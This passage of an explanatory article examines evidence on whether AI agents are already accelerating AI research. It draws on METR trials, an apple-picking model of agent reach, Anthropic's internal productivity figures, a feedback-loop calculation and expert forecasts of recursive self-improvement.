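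The agents also worked differently from people. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to settings. The two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said that ideas had been the bottleneck. METR thinks it could make the agents cheaper to run but doubts that this would raise their total gain by much.

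The test does not measure people and agents working together, which may be more productive than either alone. It is also already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which all came out after the models it did test.

### Low apples and high apples

Running an AI agent ten times might not give a company ten times the benefit, even if the agent beats a human on a budget of $2,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly, but they can reach the whole tree.

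Let h be the share of possible improvements that agents can find, and let H and G be the amounts of searching that humans and agents have done. The share of improvements still left is then

h e^(−H−G) + (1 − h) e^(−H).

Agents reduce only the first term. Suppose that they can find 40 per cent of improvements. A first run with G = 2 finds 35 per cent of all improvements, and a second run of the same length finds another 5 per cent. All further runs combined can find less than 1 per cent more. The best plan is therefore to use agents first and then go back to paying people.

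In most of the growth models, a single number, A, describes the state of a technology, but in the apple-picking model, two equally fast programs can differ in how much an agent can improve them. An agent can still find many easy improvements in a program that only people have worked on, while only difficult ones are left if agents have already worked on it. Each new generation of AI then brings a one-time jump in progress, after which research returns to its earlier pace.

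Experience with agents partly supports this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a training program over two days, and some 20 of them together made it about 11 per cent faster. He called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT contest, two patches from AI systems each cut training time by about 1 per cent, while Muon, a training method that a human contestant invented, cut it by 21 per cent. Muon has since spread to much larger models. But a 1 per cent gain is normal for recent human records too, so the comparison with Muon makes the agents look weaker than they are.

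On what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at between a week and a month of professional work. They also give two reasons why progress might look smoother than the model suggests. Companies release new AI models so often that individual jumps may be hard to distinguish, and human discoveries can create new easy improvements for agents to find.

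Self-improvement doesn't have to fade in a second version of the model, where the improvements that agents find also extend the reach of the next generation. Progress sustains itself if each doubling of the agents' reach uncovers enough improvements to more than double it again. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of today's agents, which nobody can count in advance.

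### Records from inside the laboratories

AI companies can observe their own research far better than outsiders can. The most detailed account so far is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026. The table shows its main figures and how the company obtained them.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | a few per cent (before February 2025) | over 80 per cent (May 2026) | automatic attribution of lines |
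| Lines of code per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 (spring 2026) | count, with 2024 set to 1 |
| Research staff's output compared with no AI | – | 4-fold (March 2026) | median estimate of 130 employees |
| Speed-up of a small training program | 3-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold (April 2026) | same test for each model |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26 per cent (late 2025) | 76 per cent (May 2026) | Claude judged the sessions |
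| Next step better than the researcher's | 51 per cent (November 2025) | 64 per cent (April 2026) | Claude judged 129 chosen moments |

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Part of the extra code goes into tools and repairs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. More code also takes longer to check, and human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

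Different starting points explain most of the gap between the 52-fold speed-up and the 1.5 per cent that Opus 4.8 achieved in the NanoGPT contest. Anthropic gives its models code with a lot of room for improvement, and a skilled person can make it four times as fast in four to eight hours. The NanoGPT code already contained two years of other people's improvements. A large gain on a fresh problem is therefore a poor guide to what agents can add to research at the frontier, as the apple-picking model predicts.

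The comparison of next steps is also biased towards the AI, because Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still informative, because both models were tested on the same moments, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

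In another test, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

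Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). This share does not directly measure how much faster research has become. If those tasks used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time and now take none, the same research takes 74 per cent as long, which makes it about 35 per cent faster. The gain is larger if AI also does useful work that people would never have started.

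OpenAI has published less of the information needed for such a calculation. It says that nearly every part of the company uses AI assistance. The hundredfold rise in computing power for its internal coding agents shows how much it relies on them, but this figure measures the resources used for research rather than the results. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

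### A calculation of the feedback loop

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these figures to estimate whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. With staff and computing power held fixed, it does so if

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

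They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests.

The first term, r, is the return to research, which they set to 1. They set the last term to 6.5 because, across many models compared, the index rises by about 4.5 points when the computing power used for training doubles (6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

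The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. If efficiency doubles, the index rises by 4.5 points, and 4.5 rises of about 15 per cent roughly double research effort. When r is 1, that is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume no clear benefit from AI at the earlier date, partly because of METR's first trial, and for the later date they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only 48 per cent, and progress would gradually slow if nothing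 else changed.

Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of about 0.56. A loop of this strength fails the test, but it could still speed up the AI industry considerably. While staff and computing power keep growing, each improvement leads to 0.56 further improvements, which lead to 0.31 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 including the first. If the loop kept this strength, algorithms would eventually improve at about 2.3 times the rate that growth in staff and computing power alone would produce.

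The result is sensitive to the inputs. Only the first row of the table is from the paper. The other rows come from putting other plausible values into its formula, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Assumption | Rise in effort needed per point | Estimated rise per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the paper | 15 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7 per cent | 9 per cent | 1.18 |
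| Staff produce twice as much, not four times | 15 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.28 |
| Gain applies only to staff, a third of research spending | 15 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.19 |
| Tenfold improvement, and gain applies only to staff | 7 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.39 |
| Whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points | 15 per cent | 19 per cent | 1.13 |

The second row replaces the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress with the highest published one. This raises r to about 2.1, which reverses the conclusion. Any estimate above about sevenfold a year would also reverse it. Both estimates are uncertain, because the lower one covers only the first stage of training and companies disclose little about the computing power behind their recent models. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold a year now that companies run so many agents, which would lower r again.

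The fourfold gain is no more certain. It is the median of staff members' guesses about their own gains, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. If its staff overrated AI by the same factor as the programmers in METR's first trial, the real gain was about 2.7-fold. The staff were also describing work with Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

A more important problem is that the gain is in what staff produce, and staff are only one input to research. The paper acknowledges this but calculates its 9 per cent as if all research effort had quadrupled. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If the rest of research effort is computing power that AI has not made more productive, a fourfold gain for staff raises total effort by only about 59 per cent (4^(1/3) = 1.59). This correction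 is large enough to cancel the effect of the tenfold estimate.

The last row suggests the opposite. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the authors expect recent points to have added more than earlier ones because AI has only recently become able to do research tasks by itself. If the first eight points added nothing, each of the last eight added about 19 per cent, which is enough for the loop to sustain itself.

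Two of the authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, write that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. That is a reasonable guess if each generation of AI adds more to research than the last. But plausible estimates of the loop's strength run from 0.2 to 1.2, so the data don't show how far away the threshold is. Cunningham helped write the calibration, the apple-picking model and the NanoGPT study, so they are not independent assessments.

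### The overall pace of AI progress

If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, AI systems should be improving faster than before. This test doesn't require estimating how much any one employee or agent contributes, but METR points out that the effect shows up late, because a better research process raises the index only after a company has trained and tested a new model.

The effect may also be hard to see. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, their formula implies that the index should rise by about 17 points a year, well over half of it from computing power. If algorithms suddenly improved ninefold a year, which is twice the growth rate on a log scale, the index would rise by about 24 points a year. Doubling the pace of research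 would therefore make the index rise only about 40 per cent faster.

The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 in roughly 15 months, or about 13 points a year. This shows no sign of acceleration, although two models from one company can't establish a trend. The rise is also smaller than the most favourable version of the calibration predicts. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and the value of 6.5 were right, better algorithms alone would have raised the index by nearly 19 points in that time. One of these two figures is probably too high, at least for these models.

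Anthropic argues that progress is accelerating. Its evidence is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to the company, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Its examples are Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which managed 90-minute tasks a year later; and Claude Opus 4.6, which managed 12-hour tasks a year after that.

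These examples don't show that AI's contribution to research caused the faster trend. The first year, when Claude wrote just a few per cent of Anthropic's code, contains about four and a half doublings, compared with only three in the second, when Claude wrote far more. Three models are too few to show that progress slowed, but the faster trend seems to have begun before AI took over much of the work. Larger training runs and new training methods are more likely to have started it.

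Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which predates most of the evidence from 2026, gives a reason to distrust steep rises in test scores. Once a test becomes popular, companies treat it as a goal and buy training data that closely resembles it. Scores then shoot up because researchers are focusing on that kind of problem. The essay predicts that AI will make research easier and faster without an obvious acceleration, since research also depends on messy judgments about data that are hard to score. It was a response to the forecast *AI 2027*, in which AI systems eventually speed up AI research a hundredfold. A reader replied that the forecast already assumes AI systems as good as the best researchers at the whole job, so the disagreement is about when such systems will exist and how much they will speed up research.

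People at the laboratories expect more. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its systems. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, and whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the return to research. METR asked about acceleration itself in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median professional-level forecaster gave 8 per cent.

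Anthropic also argues that "compounding acceleration" would follow even if AI never learned to choose good research directions, because people could do that small part of the work and leave the rest to Claude. This argument supports a large speed-up but not a compounding one, because the work left to people limits the total gain unless their share keeps shrinking.
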